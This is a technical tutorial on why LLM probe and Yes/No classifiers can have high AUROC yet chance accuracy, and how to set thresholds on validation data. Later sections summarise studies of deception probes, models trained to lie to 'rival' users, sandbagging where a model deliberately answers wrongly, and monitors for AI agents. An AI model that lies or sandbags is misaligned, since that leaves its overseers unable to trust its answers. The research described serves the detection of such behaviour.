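# Linear probes with high AUROC and chance accuracy, and how to set a decision threshold on validation data

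## Scores, thresholds, accuracy and AUROC

A binary classifier sorts examples into two classes, positive and negative. Most classifiers compute a score for each example, a real number that is higher the more the example looks like a positive. They label the example positive if its score is above a decision threshold, and negative otherwise. Researchers build such classifiers from large language models, for instance to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, or whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. The score comes either from a linear probe, a small add-on classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, or from how strongly the model prefers the answer "Yes" to "No".

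Accuracy and AUROC are two common measures of how well such a classifier works. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right at a given threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative, whatever the threshold. A classifier can therefore rank almost every positive above almost every negative and still get only half its decisions right on balanced data (as many positives as negatives), because the threshold is in the wrong place.

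Often nobody chose the decision threshold deliberately. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, separates scoring from deciding: estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, while choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision. The library's classifiers nevertheless make the decision with a hard-coded default threshold, which is 0.5 for probabilities and 0 for other decision scores. A language model that answers Yes or No also has a default threshold.

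### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, typically several thousand numbers long, and these vectors are the model's activations. Getting a single vector h per example requires picking a layer and a token. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used the last token of the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and chose the layer and token by experiment. They copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. For LLaMA-2-13B, they chose layer 15 and the punctuation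 mark that ends the statement.

A linear probe turns the vector into a score:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The intercept b is a single number that shifts every score by the same amount.

Logistic regression, which *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes as the most common type of probe, converts the score into a probability p = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It fits the weights w and intercept b together by minimizing the average log loss on labelled examples. The log loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. A positive with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one with p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights because an activation vector often has more dimensions than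 there are training examples. Since σ(0) = 0.5, thresholding the score at 0 gives the same decisions as thresholding the probability at 0.5.

The other common method finds w without optimisation. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative training examples, μ₋, from that of the positives, μ₊, so w = μ₊ − μ₋. If activations had only two numbers, with μ₊ = (3, 1) and μ₋ = (1, 0), then w would be (2, 1), and the means would project to w·μ₊ = 7 and w·μ₋ = 2. A natural boundary is halfway between them, at 4.5, which gives b = −4.5. A new example with h = (2.5, 1) then scores w·h + b = 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 and counts as positive.

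That halfway rule is one of several choices. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) both put the boundary at the midpoint of the projected means. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* keeps the difference of means as w but fits b by logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean activation from the data and then use no intercept. This is equivalent to the midpoint rule when the classes are balanced, but otherwise the boundary shifts towards the mean of the larger class. It also only makes sense for new activations if they are centred in a comparable way.

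Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means always finds the better direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can separate the classes better when the line between their means is not the best axis of separation. But Marks and Tegmark show that it can also tilt away from the intended direction if some other feature of the text varies along an overlapping direction. In their tests on unfamiliar datasets, the difference of means did worse than logistic regression on the smallest LLaMA-2 model and about equally well on the two larger ones. What follows depends more on the fact that w determines the order of the examples and b determines where zero falls among them.

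### The Yes/No margin

A language model can also supply a score without any probe. The user shows it the example, asks a question that calls for Yes or No, and reads the model's output at the position where the answer begins. At that position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a real number, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The Yes/No margin is the difference between two of the logits:

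m = z(Yes) − z(No)

Since both probabilities have the same total underneath, it cancels, and the margin also equals log p(Yes) − log p(No).

Many researchers prefer a probability to a margin, and renormalise over the two tokens so that the rest of the vocabulary drops out:

q = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, used this score when they questioned medical models about X-rays, skin lesions and tissue samples. They also show that picking the likelier answer token is the same as setting a threshold of 0.5 on q. The numerators of q and 1 − q are p(Yes) and p(No), and their denominators are the same, so q exceeds 0.5 exactly when Yes is likelier than No. The equivalent threshold on m is 0. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models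 as risk scores*, make the same connection for multiple-choice questions about census respondents, with the answer letters A and B in place of Yes and No. Because language models tend to favour an option for its position in the list, Cruz and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the scores.

The equivalence covers only the choice between those two tokens. The model's most likely first token may be something else, such as "The". And if the software samples the answer in proportion to the probabilities, the same example can come out Yes on one run and No on the next, which can't happen with a fixed threshold. Wienholt and colleagues instructed their models to reply with a single token, yes or no, and stopped the output there. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on the memory of long-running AI agents, leaves out any judgement in which neither verdict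 token appears and counts it as a scoring error. Giving such cases a score in the middle of the scale would misrepresent missing data as uncertainty.

The margin and q rank examples identically, because one rises whenever the other does. It is still useful to store the margin, because probabilities bunch up near 1, as *Memory Is a Derivation* notes, while log-odds keep near-ties apart. In single-precision arithmetic, every margin above about 17 becomes a probability of exactly 1, which loses the order among those examples.

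The raw probability p(Yes) can rank examples differently from the margin. If one example has p(Yes) = 0.30 and p(No) = 0.10, and another has p(Yes) = 0.45 and p(No) = 0.50, the raw probability ranks the second higher, but the margin ranks the first higher. In tests by Wienholt and colleagues, the renormalised score usually ranked examples better than the raw probability. With the 27-billion-parameter version of the medical model MedGemma, the renormalised score had an average AUROC of 0.819 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, against 0.777 for the raw probability. The raw probability was slightly better on two of the six datasets, for instance by 0.796 to 0.783 on images of bowel tissue. So it is worth checking which score ranks better before setting a threshold.

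### Ten examples by hand

For example, five positives might have margins of 5.1, 4.6, 4.4, 3.9 and 3.2, and five negatives might have margins of 3.6, 3.0, 2.7, 2.2 and 1.8. All ten margins are above zero, so the model answers Yes every time.

Any threshold sorts these examples into four groups, and a table of the four counts is the confusion matrix. True positives are positives above the threshold, and false negatives are positives below it. False positives are negatives above the threshold, and true negatives are negatives below it. Three rates follow from the counts:

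- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of positives above the threshold. Medical papers call it sensitivity, and others recall.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of negatives above the threshold. Specificity is 1 − FPR.
- Accuracy is the number of true positives and true negatives together, divided by the number of examples.

| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
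|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 3.4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 3.8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 90% |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% |

Accuracy is 50%, the same as chance, at the default threshold and 90% at a threshold of 3.1, with the same model, prompt and scores. A margin of 3.1 corresponds to a probability of q = 0.957, so a user working with probabilities would have to require nearly 96% before accepting a Yes. In the table, a threshold of 3.8 also gives 90% accuracy, but it misses one positive, while 3.1 accepts one negative. The choice between these two thresholds depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

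Accuracy can also mislead when the classes are unequal. With 5 positives and 95 negatives, a classifier that scores every example below the threshold is 95% accurate but detects no positives. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which gives that classifier 0.5. It equals ordinary accuracy when there are equally many positives and negatives, as scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* notes. Youden's J is TPR − FPR, so balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2 and the same threshold maximises both. At a threshold of 3.1, the ten examples have J = 0.8 and balanced accuracy 0.9.

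### The ROC curve and AUROC

Each threshold gives one pair of TPR and FPR, called its operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold drops from above the highest score to below the lowest. For the ten examples, the curve starts at (0, 0) and rises straight up to a TPR of 0.8, because the four highest margins all belong to positives. It then moves right to an FPR of 0.2 at the negative with margin 3.6, and up to a TPR of 1 at the positive with margin 3.2. From there it runs along the top through the remaining negatives to (1, 1), which is the default threshold's operating point. The area under the curve is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96.

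You can get the same number without drawing anything, by pairing every positive with every negative and finding the fraction of pairs in which the positive scores higher. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, and only one is out of order, the positive at 3.2 with the negative at 3.6, so the fraction is 24/25 = 0.96. Hanley and McNeil (1982) set out this equivalence for radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They count a pair as 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average over all pairs.

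Ties matter for coarse scores but hardly at all for margins with many decimal places. Hanley and McNeil computed the AUROC for 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, which a reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of the 2,958 pairs, 2,487 were in the right order and 310 were tied, so counting each tie as half gave an AUROC of (2,487 + 155)/2,958 = 0.893. They put its standard error at 0.032, so an AUROC from a hundred examples is uncertain in the second decimal place, and one from ten examples is useful only as an illustration.

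An AUROC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, and random scores give 0.5 on average. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score carries information but tends to rank negatives above positives, which can happen when someone swaps the labels.

The pair count uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves AUROC the same. For example, subtracting 3.1 from all ten margins shifts their range from 1.8 to 5.1 down to −1.3 to 2.0. This raises accuracy at a threshold of zero from 50% to 90%, but AUROC is still 0.96. AUROC therefore can't be used to choose the threshold. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) stress this limitation in their tutorial, *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, and add that two classifiers with equal AUROC can differ considerably at the operating point needed in practice.

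### Training, validation and test data

The threshold of 3.1 was chosen using the labels of the same ten examples on which it reached 90% accuracy. This accuracy is possible with these scores, but it is not a fair estimate for new examples, because the threshold may fit chance features of these ten. The usual safeguard is to split the labelled data into three parts before starting.

The training split is for fitting the probe, which means finding w and b or the class means. The validation split is for choosing which layer to read, how strongly to penalize the weights, and which threshold to use. The test split is for measuring the classifier after all those choices are made. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) follows this order, computing the class means on the training split alone and using validation performance to select among its trained classifiers. A Yes/No margin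 involves no fitting, so Wienholt and colleagues needed only two splits. For their larger datasets, they drew 10,000 images and used 5,000 to select the threshold and the other 5,000 to evaluate it.

Although the training examples already have scores and labels, the threshold should be set on a separate validation split because training scores are not typical of scores on new examples. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples almost perfectly, separating positives and negatives much more widely than it will on new examples. A threshold placed in that wide gap may later fall in the middle of one class's scores. The scikit-learn manual therefore tells users never to tune the threshold on the data used to train the classifier.

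## How a score can rank well and still classify at chance

Subtracting 3.1 from the ten margins in the earlier example raised the accuracy without changing the AUROC. Shifting all the scores by the same amount can also greatly reduce the accuracy, again without changing the AUROC.

### Changes that preserve the order

Adding a constant is one example of a strictly increasing function, meaning one where a larger input always gives a larger output. Replacing every score s with g(s), for any such function g, leaves AUROC unchanged because every pair keeps its order and tied scores stay tied. The whole ROC curve also stays the same, because thresholds can still divide the examples into the same higher and lower groups.

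Unlike AUROC, accuracy at a fixed threshold t can change when g is applied to the scores. Comparing g(s) with t is equivalent to comparing s with the value that g maps to t, so applying g effectively moves the threshold. If g adds 3 to every score, a threshold of 0 on the new scores is equivalent to a threshold of −3 on the old ones. Doubling every score, however, changes no decisions at a threshold of 0. A programmer who applies the sigmoid but keeps the threshold at 0, instead of changing it to 0.5, will label every example positive.

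In a linear probe, the added constant is the intercept b. Two probes with the same w and different values of b have the same AUROC on every dataset, even if one labels everything positive and the other labels everything negative. A Yes/No margin has no fitted intercept, but a bias towards "Yes" of similar size on every example has the same effect.

The function has to be strictly increasing, because one that is flat over part of its range creates ties, and ties change AUROC. Thresholding is the extreme case, since it turns every score into 1 or 0. A random positive then scores higher than a random negative with probability TPR × (1 − FPR), and the two tie with probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR). Counting ties as half gives (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is the balanced accuracy. So computing AUROC from a model's Yes/No answers instead of its margins gives balanced accuracy. If the model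 always answers Yes, the result is 0.5 however well the margins rank the examples.

### Two normal distributions

A simple model shows how far the threshold has to be from the scores to do this damage. Let the negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation 1, and the positives' scores a normal distribution with mean a + 2 and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's is then also normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

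AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.921

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula does not contain the mean a, so AUROC is 0.921 wherever the scores lie.

At a threshold t, TPR is Φ(a + 2 − t) and FPR is Φ(a − t). The best threshold for balanced accuracy is the midpoint between the means, t = a + 1, where TPR is Φ(1) = 0.841, FPR is 0.159, and balanced accuracy is 84.1%. At the default threshold of 0, a matters a great deal:

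| Mean of negatives, a | Midpoint of the two means | TPR at 0 | FPR at 0 | Balanced accuracy at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 50.1% |
| −3 | −2 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 57.9% |
| −2 | −1 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 73.9% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 84.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 73.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.841 | 57.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 51.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 50.1% |

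Because the default threshold is 0, the midpoint equals the offset in standard deviations. An offset of half a standard deviation lowers balanced accuracy only slightly, to 81.2%. An offset of two standard deviations removes most of the advantage over chance, and an offset of three removes nearly all of it. With a = 3, only about one negative in 740 scores below zero, so the classifier labels almost every example positive.

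A better score does not help if the default threshold stays below nearly all the negatives. Raising the positives' mean to a + 4 increases AUROC to 0.998, but balanced accuracy at a = 3 is still 50.1%. The positives were already above the threshold, so raising their scores further doesn't fix the misclassified negatives.

### What a high AUROC guarantees

A high AUROC guarantees that a good threshold exists, even if the scores aren't normally distributed. For any sample of labelled examples, let J be the largest value of TPR − FPR at any threshold. TPR is then at most FPR + J at every threshold, and it can't exceed 1, so the whole ROC curve lies on or below min(1, FPR + J).

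This line starts at height J on the left-hand side of the plot, climbs at 45 degrees, and reaches the top at an FPR of 1 − J. The only part of the unit square above it is a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − J. The triangle's area is (1 − J)²/2, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)²/2

Solving for J gives J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the best threshold on the sample satisfies

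best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2)

| AUROC | Guaranteed balanced accuracy at the best threshold | Balanced accuracy at the midpoint if both classes are normal with equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.684 | 0.724 |
| 0.90 | 0.776 | 0.818 |
| 0.95 | 0.842 | 0.878 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.950 |

AUROC alone can't give a stronger guarantee, because some sets of scores only just meet this one. In the worst case at an AUROC of 0.90, 55% of the positives score above every negative, 55% of the negatives score below every positive, and the remaining 45% of each class are mixed at random. A threshold in the mixed range classifies the separated examples and half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 77.6%.

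Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the same inequality to put an upper limit on AUROC. In place of J, they use the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. No detector's TPR − FPR can exceed this distance, so a small distance limits every detector's AUROC. At a distance of 0.1, the limit is about 0.6. Someone with a trained classifier who knows its AUROC but not J can use the inequality in the other direction, to get a lower limit on J.

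If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 but an accuracy of 50% at the default threshold on the same balanced sample, another threshold would have classified at least 84.2% of those examples correctly using the same scores. The default threshold therefore accounts for at least 34 percentage points of the shortfall. On one task in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a language model that answers questions about another model's activations had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83, so some threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of at least 0.708.

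But the guarantee applies only to the sample used to measure the AUROC. Finding the guaranteed threshold requires that sample's labels, so it is an oracle threshold, and the derivation doesn't connect it to the best threshold on any other data. In the two-normal model, suppose the validation scores have a = 0 and the test scores have a = 3. AUROC is 0.921 on both. The best validation threshold is 1, which on the test data gives a TPR of nearly 1, an FPR of 0.977 and a balanced accuracy of 51.1%. A threshold of 4 would have given 84.1%. Whether validation data can supply a good threshold depends on whether the scores lie in the same place in both datasets, which AUROC does not measure.

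The inequality is arithmetic, so it holds for samples of any size, but a high AUROC in a small sample may be luck. With three positives and three negatives, random scores rank all the positives above all the negatives one time in twenty. Some threshold then classifies those six examples perfectly, but on average it would do no better than chance on new ones.

### Accuracy on unbalanced data

A bad threshold produces an accuracy near 50% only when the classes are balanced. With other base rates, it can produce an accuracy that looks excellent or absurdly low. The table uses the two-normal model again, now with 10% positives.

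| Position of the threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below the midpoint | 1.000 | 0.999 | 10.1% | 50.1% |
| At the midpoint | 0.841 | 0.159 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1.1 above the midpoint | 0.461 | 0.018 | 93.0% | 72.1% |
| 4 above the midpoint | 0.001 | 0.000 | 90.0% | 50.1% |

A threshold far above the scores labels nearly everything negative and gets 90.0% accuracy, compared with 84.1% at the midpoint. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore favour a classifier that finds one positive in 740 over one that finds five in six. The threshold with the highest accuracy, 1.1 above the midpoint, gains only three points over labelling everything negative and misses more than half of the positives. That threshold can be a reasonable choice if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, since negatives are nine times as common, but its accuracy is a poor measure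 of how well the scores separate the classes.

Balanced accuracy avoids this, and so does AUROC, because every pair it compares contains one positive and one negative. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect faulty tool calls, therefore uses AUROC to compare language models that make such errors at different rates.

### The case for AUROC as the main result

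Researchers disagree about whether AUROC should be the main metric for a classifier. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use it as their primary metric because they want to know what a model's activations encode, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They trained probes to recognise deceptive answers and tested them on four kinds of lies from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. They also report recall, the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, at the default probability threshold of 0.5. They leave limits on the false positive rate to future work.

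Their results for a logistic regression probe about two-thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B show that recall means little without a false positive rate. The last column below gives the lowest false positive rate (FPR) consistent with the published AUROC and recall (TPR). Every deceptive answer above the threshold outscores every honest answer below it, so AUROC is at least TPR × (1 − FPR), and FPR is at least 1 − AUROC/TPR.

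| Kind of lie | AUROC | Recall at 0.5 | Lowest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0 |

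The probe had a recall of 0.76 on the wrong-answer lies, but its AUROC was 0.31, so it tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones. Together, these figures mean it must have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues take an earlier layer's higher recall on these lies (0.96) as a sign of a more robust decision boundary there. Recall alone can't support that, since lowering any threshold raises recall.

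AUROC is more informative about the denials of hazardous knowledge. The AUROC of 0.13 rules out the possibility that the scores are good and recall is zero only because the threshold is too high. J can't exceed AUROC either, because AUROC is at least TPR × (1 − FPR), which is at least TPR − FPR. The best possible balanced accuracy on these lies is therefore 0.565 at any threshold. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the direction their probe learned from simpler lies runs the opposite way here, which an accuracy near chance would not have shown.

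Even so, the AUROC of a probe trained on other data measures how well one direction in the activations separates the classes, so a poor AUROC doesn't prove that the information is missing. For the same denials of hazardous knowledge, Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of the dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive. Its AUROC was 0.95 on the other half.

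Other papers have more practical reasons for using AUROC. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends it as the default for yes/no tasks partly because it varies less than accuracy when the wording of the prompt changes. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies probes that judge whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question. It bases its main decision results on the ranking because the ranking carried over to new datasets but the operating point did not. Cruz and colleagues value AUROC because it separates the predictive signal in a language model's answers from the calibration of its probabilities, though they add that accurate decisions require both.

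### The case against

The simplest objection to AUROC is that most of the ROC curve may be irrelevant to the user. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives the example of a lender who scores ten loan applicants, five of whom will repay. Model A ranks them 1011101000 and model B ranks them 1110001010, from highest score to lowest, where 1 is an applicant who repays and 0 is one who defaults. AUROC is 0.80 for A and 0.72 for B. But if the lender has money for only three loans, B's top three applicants all repay, while one of A's top three defaults. A's higher AUROC comes from its ordering further down the list, where the lender makes no loans. Monitors for AI agents can have the same problem. One monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the positives with false alarms capped at 5%.

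Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, makes the deeper criticism that AUROC weighs mistakes differently for different classifiers. False positives and false negatives usually have different costs, and a classifier's best threshold depends on the ratio of those costs. If the ratio is unknown, a natural measure of performance is the loss at the best threshold, averaged over plausible ratios. Hand shows that AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but the weight on each ratio depends on how the classifier's own scores are distributed. The weights shouldn't depend on the classifier, because how much worse it is for a bank to miss a fraud than to block an honest payment depends on the bank's situation, not on which classifier it uses. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. He proposes another measure, H, which fixes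 the weights in advance.

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that the trouble comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold. They call this overly optimistic because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on test data. They instead consider using the score of a randomly chosen example as the threshold. Balanced accuracy then averages 1/4 + AUROC/2 for every classifier. Even a perfect ranking averages only 75%, because many of the thresholds fall well inside one class.

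Baranovski expresses the same fact in terms of Youden's J:

AUROC = ½ + average J

The average weights each threshold by how many scores lie near it, which is why AUROC is so insensitive to a bad default threshold. In the two-normal model, the average J is 0.421 and the largest is 0.683. With a = 3, J at the default threshold is 0.001, but fewer than one score in a thousand lies below that threshold, so that region has almost no weight in the average.

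After the reply, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) derived the inconsistency again, without relying on costs, in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. They argue that if scores are true probabilities, a belief about which probability threshold people will use should not depend on which classifier they use. They accept that AUROC is consistent when the user will select a fixed share of cases, as in medical screening with limited staff. But using AUROC then means assuming that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) base the choice of metric on how the user will set the threshold, given what the user knows about costs and base rates at that point.

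Hand's criticism is strongest against using AUROC to decide which of several classifiers will perform best in use. Flach and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect the pair-counting definition of AUROC. A claim about what activations encode depends only on that definition. The criticism also doesn't affect the inequality between AUROC and the best balanced accuracy, which concerns a single classifier on a single sample and involves no costs.

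A paper can also avoid much of the dispute by publishing more than one number. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a language model as a detector of alignment failures, uses AUROC as its primary metric and also reports the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are truly positive. It reports F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold chosen on one half of the data and applied to the other. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the default threshold lowers F1.

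## Finding out whether the threshold is at fault, and why

When a classifier is only 50% accurate on balanced data, either its threshold is in the wrong place or its scores don't separate the classes. A new threshold fixes only the first problem. The checks below distinguish the two problems, starting with the quickest check. They require labelled examples, which should come from the validation split.

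### Counting the decisions

The first thing to check is the share of examples that the classifier labels positive, because on balanced data this share limits the accuracy. If the classifier labels a fraction r of the examples positive, and r is below one half, its accuracy is at most ½ + r. It reaches that limit only if all of those examples really are positive. If r is above one half, the limit is ½ + (1 − r). So a classifier that labels 97% of a balanced sample positive can't be more than 53% accurate, however good its scores are.

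Chance accuracy is more worrying when the classifier labels about half the examples positive. TPR and FPR are then both 0.5, so the ROC curve passes through the centre of the plot. Since the curve never falls, the area under it can't exceed 0.75.

The confusion matrix also shows which kind of error the classifier makes. *Truth is Universal* (2024), a study of lie detection, trained a classifier called TTPD on true and false statements about several topics and tested it on a held-out topic. On statements such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia", TTPD made about 200 errors, all of them false statements classified as true. The AUROC along its truth direction was 1.0, so the scores fully separated true statements from false ones, but the decision boundary was in the wrong place.

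Errors in both directions suggest that the classes overlap, so moving the threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other. *Truth is Universal* also tested its classifiers on 104 replies from role-playing scenarios, all clearly lies or clearly truthful. TTPD got about eight wrong, nearly all of them lies, with an AUROC of about 1.00. An ordinary logistic regression probe got about 22 wrong, 16 lies and 6 truthful replies, with an AUROC of only about 0.86.

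Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, summarize the confusion matrix as the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose right answer is Yes and the other on questions whose right answer is No. Only 9 of the 29 language models they tested did better than chance on this measure. It is good for detecting one-sided answers, but it can't show whether a model's margins rank the questions well, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 0 either way.

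### Plotting the scores

Plotting a histogram of the scores for each class on the same axis, with the default threshold marked, often shows whether the threshold is at fault. It is if the two classes form separate humps on the same side of the threshold. If the histograms lie on top of each other, the problem is that the scores don't separate the classes. Several humps within one class suggest that the data combine groups with different offsets. Margins and logits work better for this plot than probabilities, which pile up at 0 and 1.

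The offset quantifies what the picture shows. When the default threshold is 0, the offset is the middle of the scores divided by a standard deviation, which can be defined in two ways. The two-normal model earlier used the standard deviation within each class. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) divides the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins, which is larger because it also includes the gap between the classes. In the two-normal model, this second standard deviation is √2 instead of 1, so an offset of 3 in the earlier table becomes 2.1 on the paper's scale.

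On balanced data, you can compute the offset from the mean of all scores, without labels. On unbalanced data, that mean lies closer to the larger class, so the midpoint between the two class means is a better choice. A large offset explains the one-sided decisions, but the scores may still fail to separate the classes, so the next step is to check the ranking.

### Checking the ranking

Computing AUROC on the same examples that gave the poor accuracy shows whether the threshold is at fault. If AUROC is high, another threshold would have classified those examples well, by the inequality in the previous section. Wienholt and colleagues use AUROC to make this distinction for their medical models. On G1020, a collection of retinal photographs labelled for glaucoma, MedGemma-27B had an AUROC of 0.494 (95% confidence interval 0.437 to 0.551), so no threshold could make its score useful.

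An AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe's direction in the activations ranks examples no better than chance, though another direction might do better. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that the ranking is reversed.

Deception probes can rank examples in reverse on new data. In a test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes were trained to detect deceptive replies in role-playing dialogues. Their AUROCs on sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers test questions wrongly, were between 0.157 and 0.273. Since Youden's J can't exceed AUROC, no threshold could give any of these probes a balanced accuracy above 64%. Multiplying the scores by −1 would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to do this requires labelled sandbagging examples. The cause of the reversal is unclear, but the probes may have learned something about style or format, because the role-playing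 data are free dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) traces one kind of reversal to the training labels. In the experiment, a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The true bit and the answer the model should give are identical on ally trials but opposite on rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either one.

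Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial he evaluated. A truth probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them, and the first probe's low AUROC wasn't evidence that the model had hidden or lost it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu can't say how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The remedy for a reversed score is therefore better training data, because flipping the sign would correct the rival trials but reverse the ally trials.

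He also found that retraining a probe can make the model appear to have changed. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a fixed probe, trained once on a reference prompt, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Anyone who compares AUROC across prompts or model versions should therefore report results for a fixed probe as well.

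### Checking each dataset separately

Validation data often combine several datasets or topics, and AUROC on the combined data compares examples across them as well as within them. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a paper about predicting whether a model will solve a problem, splits the pooled value into two parts:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of positive–negative pairs in which both examples come from the same group. With many small groups, λ is tiny, so the pooled AUROC barely reflects how well the probe ranks examples within a group.

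Differences between groups can inflate the pooled AUROC. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size, A is 90% negative, B is 90% positive, and a probe scores every example in A as 0 and every example in B as 1. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the AUROC within each dataset is 0.5 because all the scores are tied.

In practice, pooled AUROC can be much higher than AUROC within a single task or question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor that used only the difficulty of an AI agent's task. Its AUROC was 0.9454 pooled and 0.5000 within tasks. Predictors that used information from the runs had AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752 pooled, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), the gap between a model's top logits predicted correct answers with a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 among answers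 to the same question. About 99% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC compared answers to different questions.

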